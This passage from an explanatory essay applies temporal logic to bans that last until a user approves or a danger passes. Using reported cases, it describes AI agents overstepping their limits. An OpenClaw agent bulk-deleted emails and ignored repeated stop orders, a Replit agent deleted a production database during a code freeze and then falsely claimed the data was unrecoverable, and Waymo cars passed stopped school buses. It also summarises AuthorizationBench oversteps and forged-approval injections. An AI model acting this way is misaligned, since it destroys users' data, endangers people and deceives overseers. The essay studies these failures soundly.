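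G(c → (¬delete(m) W approve(m)))

The trace {c} {approve(17)} {delete(18)} breaks this rule at step 3 but satisfies the single-use formula, since it contains one approval followed by one deletion. The trace {c} {approve(17)} {approve(18)} {delete(17)} {delete(18)} satisfies the rule with the variable but violates the single-use formula. Naming the message is thus one way to let a user approve several deletions in advance.

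The Italian DVD rule in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* also works this way. The release of each new DVD creates a separate prohibition on lending that DVD. Each prohibition binds everyone registered with an Italian library, so different people can break the same one.

A monitor for such rules needs a table with an entry for each message instead of the single flag. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that keeps such tables. In a case study with Google, researchers split logs of more than 26 billion events into slices and checked them with MonPoly, so the size of an inbox should not be a problem.

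Even the name of an object may not be specific enough. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an approval to write to a file. Nobody withdrew the approval, but it went stale when another session changed the file.

### Permission that expires

The steps of a trace don't measure time. A second may pass between two of them, or a weekend. Metric temporal logic adds a timestamp to each step and an interval to each operator. With P for "at this step or an earlier one", P[0,60] r is true if the user approved at most 60 minutes ago. An approval that lasts an hour is then:

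G(a → P[0,60] r)

Suppose the user gives the instruction at minute 0 and approves at minute 10, and the agent deletes one email at minute 50 and another at minute 75. The first deletion is allowed because the approval is 40 minutes old, but by the second the approval is 65 minutes old, so that deletion is a breach. *Maris* (2025), a system for enforcing privacy policies on groups of AI agents, has a rule of the same form. The rule requires a database query in the 3,600 seconds before an agent sends outreach messages to patients.

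The interval includes zero, so an approval in the same step as the deletion counts, even if the agent acted before getting it. Excluding zero fixes this, but it would also reject an approval given before the deletion if the log rounds times to whole seconds and both happened within the same second.

A prohibition also needs an operator that looks back from the action. One of MonPoly's examples is a policy that requires a manager to approve any published report within six days. That policy looks forward from the publication, so people can publish first and get approval later.

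The "since" operator also takes an interval, so one formula can combine an expiry date with withdrawal and a named message:

G(delete(m) → (¬withdraw(m) S[0,60] approve(m)))

If at minute 10 the user approves the deletion of message 17, but withdraws that approval at minute 20, the agent breaches the prohibition by deleting the message at minute 30, even though the user gave the approval only 20 minutes earlier.

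The formulas above start the hour when the user approves, so an agent that begins late has less time. The hour can instead start when the agent first uses the permission. In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) give the example of bank customers who may be overdrawn for at most 30 consecutive days. Those 30 days start when the balance goes negative, not when the bank grants the overdraft. They add that when such a permission ends, the original obligation usually returns.

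A time limit can also be ambiguous when the action itself takes time. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) includes a disaster-relief rule that forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting earthquake shocks. Under the paper's definition, such a ban can forbid either starting the action within the limit or only both starting and finishing it within the limit. Building a shelter takes 4 time units in the paper's model, so on the second reading nobody could break the rule. Someone who gives an agent an hour to clear 5,000 emails should likewise say whether it may finish a batch that it started in time. The formula G(a → P[0,60] r) treats every deletion separately, so it would stop the agent mid-batch.

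### Whether a ban survives its own breach

Suppose the agent deletes one email before approval and then another: {c} {a} {a} {r} {a}. Step 2 is clearly a breach. Whether step 3 is a second one depends on whether the ban is still in force. Alechina and colleagues let a prohibition lapse immediately after the agent has broken it, unless the trigger holds again. Their formula for a breach, with Y for "at the previous step", is:

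a ∧ ¬r ∧ (c ∨ (Y(¬a ∧ ¬r) S (c ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬r)))

It is true when the agent deletes without approval and the trigger either holds now or held earlier with no deletion or approval since. The deletion at step 2 makes it false at step 3, so the second early deletion doesn't count.

The lapse matters more when breaches are penalized. In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, an earlier paper with the same lapse rule, Alechina, Dastani and Logan attach a sanction such as a fine to each breach and ask what agents can achieve within a given number of sanctions. An agent fined for one early deletion could then empty the rest of the inbox without another fine, as long as the trigger doesn't recur. The earlier paper also prints the breach formula without Y. Read literally, that version detects a breach only at the trigger step, because detecting a later one would require a to be both true and false at the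 same step.

Governatori and colleagues treat prohibitions as maintenance obligations, which stay in force until the deadline whatever the agent does. In their example, a customer must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. If the account is overdrawn from day 20 to day 30, the obligation still covers all 30 days, and the customer is in breach on each of the last 11.

For most instructions to AI agents, the ban should stay in force after a breach. The emails that remain after the first early deletion need as much protection as before, and the user still hasn't approved anything. A ban can reasonably lapse when the first breach destroys what it protected. If an agent must not tell Ana about her surprise party before Saturday and tells her on Thursday, telling her again on Friday does no further harm. To keep a ban in force, the one-flag algorithm only has to record the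 breach and continue instead of stopping. The flag then stays at "yes" until the approval comes, and step 3 counts as a second breach.

The same problem arises with deadlines in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) belongs to a line of work that combines deontic logic with branching-time logic, in which each moment can have several possible futures. According to Governatori and colleagues, such logics can express a deadline as an obligation containing an "until", which identifies the breach but doesn't specify what the agent must do afterwards. A customer who misses a payment date still has to pay, but a wedding cake is no use after the wedding. Governatori and colleagues conclude that what the agent must do after missing a deadline depends on the deadline's purpose.

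*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which formalises the obligations of driverless cars, gives a reason to doubt that an agent can work out for itself which duties survive. In its logic, an agent must do whatever all the best futures still open to it have in common. A duty to make something true at the next moment may not still be a duty when that moment comes, because a bad choice by the agent can change the set of best futures, and its duties with it. An email agent that has wrongly deleted half of a conversation might decide that the best future left is one without the other half, which is now useless. A user who wants the ban on deletion to survive a violation should therefore say so.

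Breaking a ban can also create new duties. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* calls a duty that makes up for a violation a compensatory obligation, for example "if you delete something too early, restore it and tell me". Such a duty can conflict with a ban that is still in force. Suppose an agent must not change a live website until its owner approves, and it publishes a page by mistake. Taking the page down would be another change to the website. Most deontic logics assume that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so under those logics the agent can't have a duty to take the page down while the ban forbids it. A ban that still applies after it is broken therefore needs either an exception for repairs or an order to leave everything alone and tell the owner.

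### Finding the ban from examples

Sometimes nobody has written the rule down, but there are logs of good and bad runs. Dell'Anna and colleagues study the problem of finding a trigger, a forbidden state and a release condition that together form a prohibition every bad run breaks and no good run does. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed rule quickly by reading through the logs, but no known algorithm finds a rule quickly in every case. An algorithm that did would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast solution.

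The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into logs. The puzzle has a list of clauses, each with three statements such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the task is to set the variables so that every clause contains at least one correct statement. For each variable x, the proof uses two events, u for "x is true" and v for "x is false". The logs force one further event, s, to be the trigger and another, t, to be the forbidden one. What remains is to decide which events lift the ban:

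- A good run s, v, u, t means that at least one of u and v must lift it.
- A bad run s, v, t, s, u, t means that they can't both lift it.
- Each clause becomes a good run with its three events between s and t, so at least one of the three must lift the ban.

A suitable prohibition exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The logs fix s and t, so the only difficulty is finding the release condition. The problem is NP-hard even for someone who already knows that the trigger is the user's instruction and the forbidden action is deleting an email.

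The construction also suggests a way to avoid this difficulty. The bad run s, v, t, s, u, t contains two forbidden events, and its label doesn't identify which one was premature. Suppose that whoever labels the logs marks the premature deletion itself, and that c and a are known. Then no event between the last trigger and the marked deletion can be a release. The computer treats every other event as a release and checks the resulting rule against the good runs, which is fast. The rule may be far too permissive, because any event that never appeared in one of these bad stretches would lift the ban, even a calendar reminder, so a person has to read the rule before an agent follows it.

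NP-completeness describes the worst case, and programs for solving problems like 3SAT can handle many large examples. But these programs can't find a suitable prohibition when none exists. Dell'Anna and colleagues give a good run s₁, s₂, s₃ and a bad run s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃ that no conditional prohibition can separate. If s₁ is sending a customer a reminder, the rule behind these labels might be "send only one", but a conditional prohibition can't depend on how many reminders have been sent. Dell'Anna and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest change that makes an existing prohibition fit the logs is NP-complete.

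## A person's permission as the release condition

When r is "the user approves", somebody has to decide which messages count as approval. A "yes" may come from the wrong person or answer a different question from the one the agent asked.

### What makes a permission valid

A person's approval lifts the ban on an action if it meets five requirements. The person must be entitled to give it and must know what the agent proposes. The approval must cover the action and still be in force when the agent acts. The person must also have actually given it, so an agent's prediction that they would approve is not enough.

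Suppose a shop tells its customer-service agent to pay no refund over $200 until a manager approves, and a customer types "I approve the refund". The customer is the user here, and in the email example the user's word was enough. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. They include operators, such as the shop, and users, such as the customer. Operators can restrict what users may change, and the shop has done so, so the customer isn't entitled to approve the refund. The customer's message leaves r false, and adding "I'm a manager" only gives the agent a claim to check.

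Whether an approval covers an action can be unclear even when everyone knows what the agent did. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a performer asks an agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human judge thought the extra details went beyond the instruction, while an LLM judge treated them as harmless context. A tool may also do more than the user approved. If a user approves deleting an airline's newsletter, but the only available tool deletes everything from that sender, including flight confirmations, the agent has to ask the user before going ahead.

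The knowledge requirement is about what the agent disclosed, because an agent can present the facts but can't make the user read them. Suppose it offers to delete "40 promotional emails" and attaches the list, and the user approves without opening the list. One of the 40 is a hotel booking. The approval doesn't cover the booking, because the user approved the deletion of promotional emails. If the message had said "39 promotional emails and a hotel booking", the approval would cover all 40, even if the user gave it carelessly.

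Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of the proposed commands may deserve approval. But as prompts become more frequent, an approval becomes weaker evidence that the user knew what they were allowing.

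An approval can also go out of date without anyone withdrawing it. Suppose a user told an agent to delete anything from recruiters, with no end date, and the agent saved this in its memory. Six months later, the inbox contains an invitation to a job interview. The invitation suggests that the reason for the permission no longer applies, so the agent should ask again.

The last requirement is the most disputed. Suppose a user has approved the agent's Friday clean-up 20 weeks in a row without changing the list. On the 21st Friday she is on a long flight. The agent has excellent evidence that she would approve the clean-up, but she hasn't done so, so r is false.

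### Acting on predicted consent

Here is the argument for deleting the emails while she is in the air:

1. The user made the rule so that the agent wouldn't delete anything she wants to keep.
2. If she would approve these deletions, they remove nothing she wants to keep.
3. The agent is sure that she would approve them.
4. Waiting has a cost, such as a full mailbox that rejects new messages.
5. An agent should follow an instruction in the way that best serves its purpose.

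So the agent may delete the emails now.

The argument has some force. The views of Askell and colleagues support premise 5, because they want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They also consider it a fault for Claude to check in more than a simple task requires.

The argument fails because premise 1 gives one purpose of the rule and omits another, which is to keep the decision with the user. She could have said "delete whatever you're sure I'd agree to delete", but she gave a different instruction. If the argument worked, the two instructions would mean the same thing to any confident agent, and the words "until I approve" would have no effect.

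Zhang and colleagues begin with a similar case. Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and it deletes a few promotions. She loses nothing important, but they argue that the agent still failed her because it did something she hadn't authorised. They quote the American Law Institute's legal definition of agency, under which the relationship arises when one person "manifests assent" to another acting on their behalf and under their control. Manifesting assent means showing it, so an inference about someone's state of mind doesn't qualify. The definition covers how the relationship begins rather than each later approval, so it supports the reply only by analogy.

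Premise 2 assumes that the user already has an answer and the agent only needs to guess it, but people often decide by looking at what they're asked to approve. When she sees the list, she might remember that one of the newsletters contains a discount code she meant to use, which the agent can't learn from 20 earlier Fridays.

Premise 3 is rarely true at the scale where agents work. An agent that judges 99% of emails correctly would make about 50 mistakes in an inbox of 5,000. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but an agent that assumed a "yes" to every prompt would also run every command that users now turn down. An agent's confidence is a poor safeguard because the misunderstanding that leads it to choose the wrong emails can also make it sure that the user would agree.

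Premise 4 is true, but the user can make the agent wait less often without giving up the rule. She can grant a standing permission, such as "delete newsletters older than a month without asking", and still decide everything else herself.

Emergencies are the hardest cases for this reply. Suppose an agent may not change a company's website until the owner approves, but a page is displaying customers' passwords while the owner is asleep. Many people would want the agent to take the page down to protect the customers, and that reason would be just as strong if the agent had no idea what the owner would say. An exception for emergencies therefore doesn't depend on predicted consent, and the owner can write one into the rule beforehand.

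### What developers tell their models about approval

Claude's constitution says Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants. Askell and colleagues also say a clear rule is better than case-by-case judgement when mistakes are serious, when an individual's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A user who forbids an agent to delete anything until they approve may have all three reasons in mind.

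Their guidance also applies to approvals that arrive through another agent, and how Claude should treat these depends on the direction of the message. One Claude instance, the orchestrator, may assign work to others, called subagents. Whatever a subagent returns counts as a "conversational input", like a search result or a document, and Claude should treat any instructions in it as information. If a subagent returns "the user has approved the deletions", the orchestrator should treat this as a report of an approval, which it can check against its own conversation with the user.

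When an orchestrator tells a subagent that "the user has approved", the message comes from a principal, because the orchestrator acts as the subagent's operator or user. The subagent therefore has more reason to act on it than if the message went the other way. But the orchestrator still can't create an approval that the user never gave. The constitution says something similar about operators, who can't grant users more authority than the operators themselves have. Applied to agents, this limit would mean that an orchestrator can pass on the user's permission but not expand it.

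Claude should also be more careful with messages that unlock behaviour than with messages that restrict it. The constitution's example is text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator. Without verification, Claude would be right to give it no more trust than it gives the user. But if the text only asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would do that if the user asked. Similarly, Claude shouldn't lift a temporary prohibition because of an unverified "approved", but it can reinstate one after an unverified "stop", since stopping by mistake wastes time while proceeding by mistake can destroy data.

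In the October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer response. "Delete nothing until I approve" falls into none of those categories, so it binds the model like any other instruction. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, adding a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports that the revision also adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model.

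OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for judgement in situations that instructions "don't explicitly address", but "until I approve" explicitly addresses whether to wait. This weighs against reading the subsection on context as a licence for predicted consent, even if a model remembers 20 Fridays and can infer a preference. Memory can help an agent understand a reply such as "the usual, please", but it can't replace the reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, which is another reason not to read the new one as permission to act early.

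Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Actual agents have deleted things that their users told them to leave alone.

### Two deletions without approval

Summer Yue's posts, which Willison reproduces, are the best source on what happened to her inbox in February 2026. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Goldman reports that the same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue called trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake".

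Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk. A comment in one of them begins "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and then excludes a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she ran to the computer to stop it.

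Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, TechBriefly (2026) puts the figure at more than 200 emails, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that hundreds were trashed or archived. The smaller figures fit the screenshots better because the command excluded recent mail and the emails on the list.

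Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condensed the conversation and lost her instruction. This is her diagnosis, not the result of a published investigation, but it explains why weeks of tests on a small inbox had gone well. It doesn't explain why the agent ignored the new messages she sent from 6:01 onwards. They may have reached the model without changing its behaviour, or the harness may have held them back while commands were running.

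Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act until she approved. It answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Her question had just repeated the rule, and a model could write that answer from the question alone. The answer therefore doesn't contradict her explanation, because it is no evidence that the agent still had the instruction when it was deleting emails.

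The other deletion happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building software with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the live data.

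Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), he announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but can't touch live code. All three changes work through the software around the model, so none depends on the model retaining a freeze instruction.

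The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. In a message quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin later said that the rollback had worked. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. Neither remark is evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model asked to explain a mistake can produce the sort of explanation people give, whether or not anything like panic took place. The agent was wrong about the state of the database, which it could have tested, so its account of its own motives deserves even less trust.

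### Four mistakes about permission

There are four ways an agent can wrongly act as though it had permission. The first is by losing the instruction that imposed the ban. Yue says the deletions in her inbox began this way.

An AI agent may read an unclear reply as consent. If a user writes "looks good" under a list of ten emails the agent proposes to delete, this could mean "go ahead" or only that the list is sensible. "Thanks, I'll look tonight" is friendly but doesn't give permission. The agent can clear this up with one short question, such as "Shall I delete these ten now?", which the user can answer in a word.

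An agent may stretch a real approval to cover other actions. For example, a user approves deleting ten newsletters from the inbox, and the agent also deletes similar ones from an archive folder. The approval was clear, so asking the user to repeat it wouldn't help. The agent needs to compare the action with what the user approved, and a rule that names each message forces it to do so.

Finally, the agent may accept a false report of approval from another agent or a forged email. The wording may be flawless and the action may be exactly the one described, so the agent has to check where the message came from.

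These mistakes need different remedies, but in all of them the agent is wrong about whether the ban is in force. The Replit deletion may be a different kind of failure. If the agent's later statements were accurate, it knew about the freeze and broke it anyway, so better handling of approvals would not have helped. But those statements were unreliable, and the agent may equally have lost track of the freeze.

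### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents go beyond what their users authorised. They collected 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, research and other sources, and turned each into a task in a simulated environment. They made another 242 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation, for a total of 286. Each task consists of the user's instruction, criteria for completing the task and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction. The software doesn't block those actions, and an agent can always finish the task without them.

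Four models (GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5) ran every task in three harnesses, at both low and high reasoning settings. This made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. An LLM judge checked each run for the listed actions, and agreed with a human on 97 of the 100 runs that both assessed.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, overstepped in 10.5%, and the worst, GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness, in 26.6%. Configurations that completed more tasks overstepped neither more nor less often. On 30 tasks that every configuration attempted three times, 24.3% of configuration-task pairs had an overstep in at least one of the three runs, which matters for a job that an agent repeats every week.

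The table gives the main comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one.

| Comparison | Runs with an overstep | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% | 0.77 |
| Overstepping does direct harm / does none | 17.9% / 20.8% | 0.12 |
| Malicious text in the environment / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% | 0.002 |
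| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% | below 0.001 |

Reasoning had a near-zero effect overall, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. In 91 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the forbidden action causes damage, such as lost data or money, only Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly overstepped less when the action was damaging. The stakes seem to have had little effect on the other models, so a user can't count on an agent becoming more careful because the emails are important.

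The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations known to tempt agents. Nor is it a rate of premature action. An appendix describes 14 kinds of pressure, and five of them bear on whether a permission or a limit still holds:

| Pressure | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| Prior instruction with lingering effect | An expired instruction in the agent's memory still looks valid |
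| Conflicting authorizations | A standing setting and a current instruction from the user disagree |
| Input volume beyond context capacity | A large amount of material crowds out an early detail that sets the limit |
| Conversational rationalization | Someone without authority presents a forbidden action as reasonable or urgent |
| Authorization-distorting injection | A forged policy or approval makes the action look permitted |

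The third resembles Yue's case, and the last is a false report of approval. The other nine mostly test scope, for example with a vague instruction, a tempting item next to the ones the user asked about, or an easier route than the permitted one. The paper doesn't give separate results for each kind, so its figures can't show how often forged approvals succeed.

In all 14, an LLM plays the user and refuses every proposal that exceeds the original instruction, so the agent never waits for an answer that might be "yes". For the listed actions, r therefore never comes true, and the benchmark checks G ¬a rather than ¬a W r. It correctly fails an agent that would have deleted Emily's emails one minute before her approval, but it gives full marks to an agent that would keep waiting forever after she approved.

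The result most relevant to waiting is a correlation between consulting the user and overstepping less often. Agents asked the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in those runs after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, since the simulated user always refused. But whatever made an agent ask in a particular run may also have made it careful in other ways. Zhang and colleagues say that establishing cause would take studies with real users, who may be unavailable or tired of confirming things.

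The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison, because the 14.0% includes many agents that asked only after overstepping. This happened in 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overstep. Without those 214, there are 2,034 runs in which the agent asked before any overstep, and it overstepped afterwards in 99 of them, or about 5%. That figure makes asking look somewhat better than it is, because an agent that oversteps in its first few moves has had little chance to ask beforehand.

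## The passing of a danger as the release condition

A user can lift the ban on deleting emails by saying "yes", but saying that a danger is over doesn't end it. If a driverless car must wait until no child is crossing, a passenger who says "you can go now" gives it at most some evidence that no child is crossing. An agent with this kind of release condition (r) needs to find out whether the danger has actually passed, and even a sincere answer from the right person can be wrong.

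The Texas school-bus rule mixes the two kinds of condition, because the bus driver's signal is a permission, while the bus moving off and its lights going out are facts. Neither fact exactly marks the end of the danger. The lights may still be flashing after the last child has reached the pavement, or go off while a late child is running for the door. The law uses the lights as a stand-in because an approaching driver can see them from far away but can't see a child behind the bus.

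A danger can also come back without anyone telling the agent, as when a gap in traffic closes. An approval, by contrast, stands until the user withdraws it, which normally takes a message. Many dangers are also a matter of degree. A bus's lights are on or off, but a gap in traffic may last four seconds or nine, and someone has to decide how long a gap must be to count as clear.

### A wrong answer in Austin

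On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The road is undivided, so the law's exemption for separate roadways didn't apply. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and near misses, describes what followed:

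1. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car put a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise its cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the right eastbound lane.
5. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
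6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The car had stopped when it should have, and asking for help was reasonable if it was unsure. The worker's answer was wrong, because this was a school bus and its signals were active. The car then acted on the answer as if it were conclusive. Under Texas law the bus driver could have waved the car on, but a Waymo employee in Michigan could not, so the "No" was only a report about the bus and did not give the car permission to pass.

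The question also combined two facts. A bare "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, so the trigger (c) had never occurred and there was no ban, or that it was a school bus with its signals off, so the ban didn't apply at that moment. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, writes that the worker misidentified the bus, but NTSB's account doesn't make clear which part the worker got wrong, and the board was still investigating the cause when it published the account in March 2026. Two separate questions would have made a mistake easier to catch. A safer design would also let the car proceed only after a positive report that the lights are off and the arms are in.

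Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car's query, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the passing cars did prompt it, they were a poor reason for doubt, since their drivers were passing a bus with its signals on.

### The recall and the later incidents

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because of a different fault, which it explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software of a car waiting for a school bus could determine that the car was blocking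 the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on. Waymo linked this behaviour to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025.

On this account, the car moved because its software ranked keeping out of the way above staying put. It could have done so without misreading the bus's signals as off. The fix, which Waymo installed on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, reversed that ranking. Even if the fix worked perfectly, it would not stop a car that acted on a false report that no signal was active.

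The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one case the district documented, in which a car stopped briefly and then went on while a student was crossing the street. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate) covering 2,895 vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

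That doesn't yet show that the fix failed. The later incidents could come from the old fault, more wrong answers by remote staff, or something else, and the query is partly meant to find out which. The count is also hard to interpret without a rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the query opened almost a year after the fix, and the regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

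Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but a car gets a citation only if someone catches it, and the period includes the summer holidays. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Reports from Atlanta depend on people happening to see a violation.

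Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo also declined the Austin district's request to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse than humans on school-bus violations. He doesn't show the calculation, so the figure deserves little weight, but violations are the right measure here because a car that passes a bus too early has broken the ban whether or not it hits anyone.

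### Waiting for a gap that may close

Researchers have written several wait-until-clear rules from the UK Highway Code in temporal logic. Under Rule 171, drivers at a stop sign with a solid white line must stop and wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. The temporal-logic version in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) requires the car to stop until there is a safe gap, and the gap to remain until the car enters the junction.

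The second part is needed because a safe gap can close before the car moves. Let c mean "the car reaches the line", r "there is a safe gap" and a "the car enters the junction". On the trace {c} {r} { } {a}, the gap opens at step 2 and closes at step 3, and the car pulls out in front of traffic at step 4. This trace still satisfies the ordinary ban, ¬a W r, because that ban ends permanently once r is true.

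The wording of the second part needs care, though. On the trace {c} {r} { } {r} {a, r}, a patient driver lets the first gap go and takes the next one. A formula that required every gap to last until the car enters would be false here, and would blame the driver for the traffic. For a car waiting at the line, a simpler rule works better:

G(a → r)

The car may enter only at a step where the gap exists. This rule suits a release condition that is a lasting state. It would be wrong for the email agent, whose release condition is an event, the user's approval, because it would forbid a deletion one step after the approval.

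*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) puts the same check into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and arrows with clocks attached. Each arrow can carry a guard, a condition that must hold when the car takes that arrow. The safe gap is a guard on the arrow that leads onto the junction, so the car can enter only while the gap is there.

The term "safe gap" still needs a definition. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) separates codification, which turns a rule's wording into a formula, from concretisation, which gives the formula's terms a definite meaning. An engineer might concretise "safe gap" by dividing each approaching car's distance by its speed and counting the gap as safe if every result exceeds six seconds. A car 90 metres away at 15 metres per second would arrive in exactly six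 seconds, so the gap would not count as safe.

### Measuring how clear it is

A single safe reading may be a brief lull, so a rule often requires the danger to have stayed low for a minimum time. Metric temporal logic can express such a period, and the LLM-based framework *TR2MTL* (2024) translates traffic rules into it. Signal temporal logic (STL), which *Towards formalization and monitoring of microscopic traffic parameters using temporal logic* (2021) credits to Maler and Nickovic, extends metric temporal logic to continuously varying measurements. An STL formula can contain a comparison such as x < 20 where a linear temporal logic formula would have a proposition.

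STL can also assign each formula a margin of satisfaction, which is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. Its size says how far the measurements are from changing the verdict, and a margin of exactly zero is a borderline case. The usual name for the margin is "robustness", the subject of a 2009 paper by Fainekos and Pappas that *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) cites. The margin follows from the parts of the formula:

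| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| x < 20 | 20 − x |
| ¬φ | The margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | The smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | The larger of the two margins |
| φ throughout a period | The smallest margin of φ in that period |
| φ at some time in a period | The largest margin of φ in that period |

Suppose a bus has switched off its lights, and the car's makers have added a precaution of their own. Once a second, the software rates the risk of someone stepping into the car's path on a scale from 0 to 100. The car may go only if this reading, x, has been below 20 for the last ten seconds. With H for "at every moment of the past period", the rule is:

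G(a → H[0,10] (x < 20))

From second 0 to second 14, the readings are 35, 28, 22, 18, 15, 14, 16, 12, 11, 17, 13, 12, 10, 9 and 24. The period includes both its ends, so each check covers 11 readings:

| Second | Reading now | Highest reading in the last ten seconds | Margin | May the car go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 35 | −15 | No |
| 11 | 12 | 28 | −8 | No |
| 12 | 10 | 22 | −2 | No |
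| 13 | 9 | 18 | 2 | Yes |
| 14 | 24 | 24 | −4 | No |

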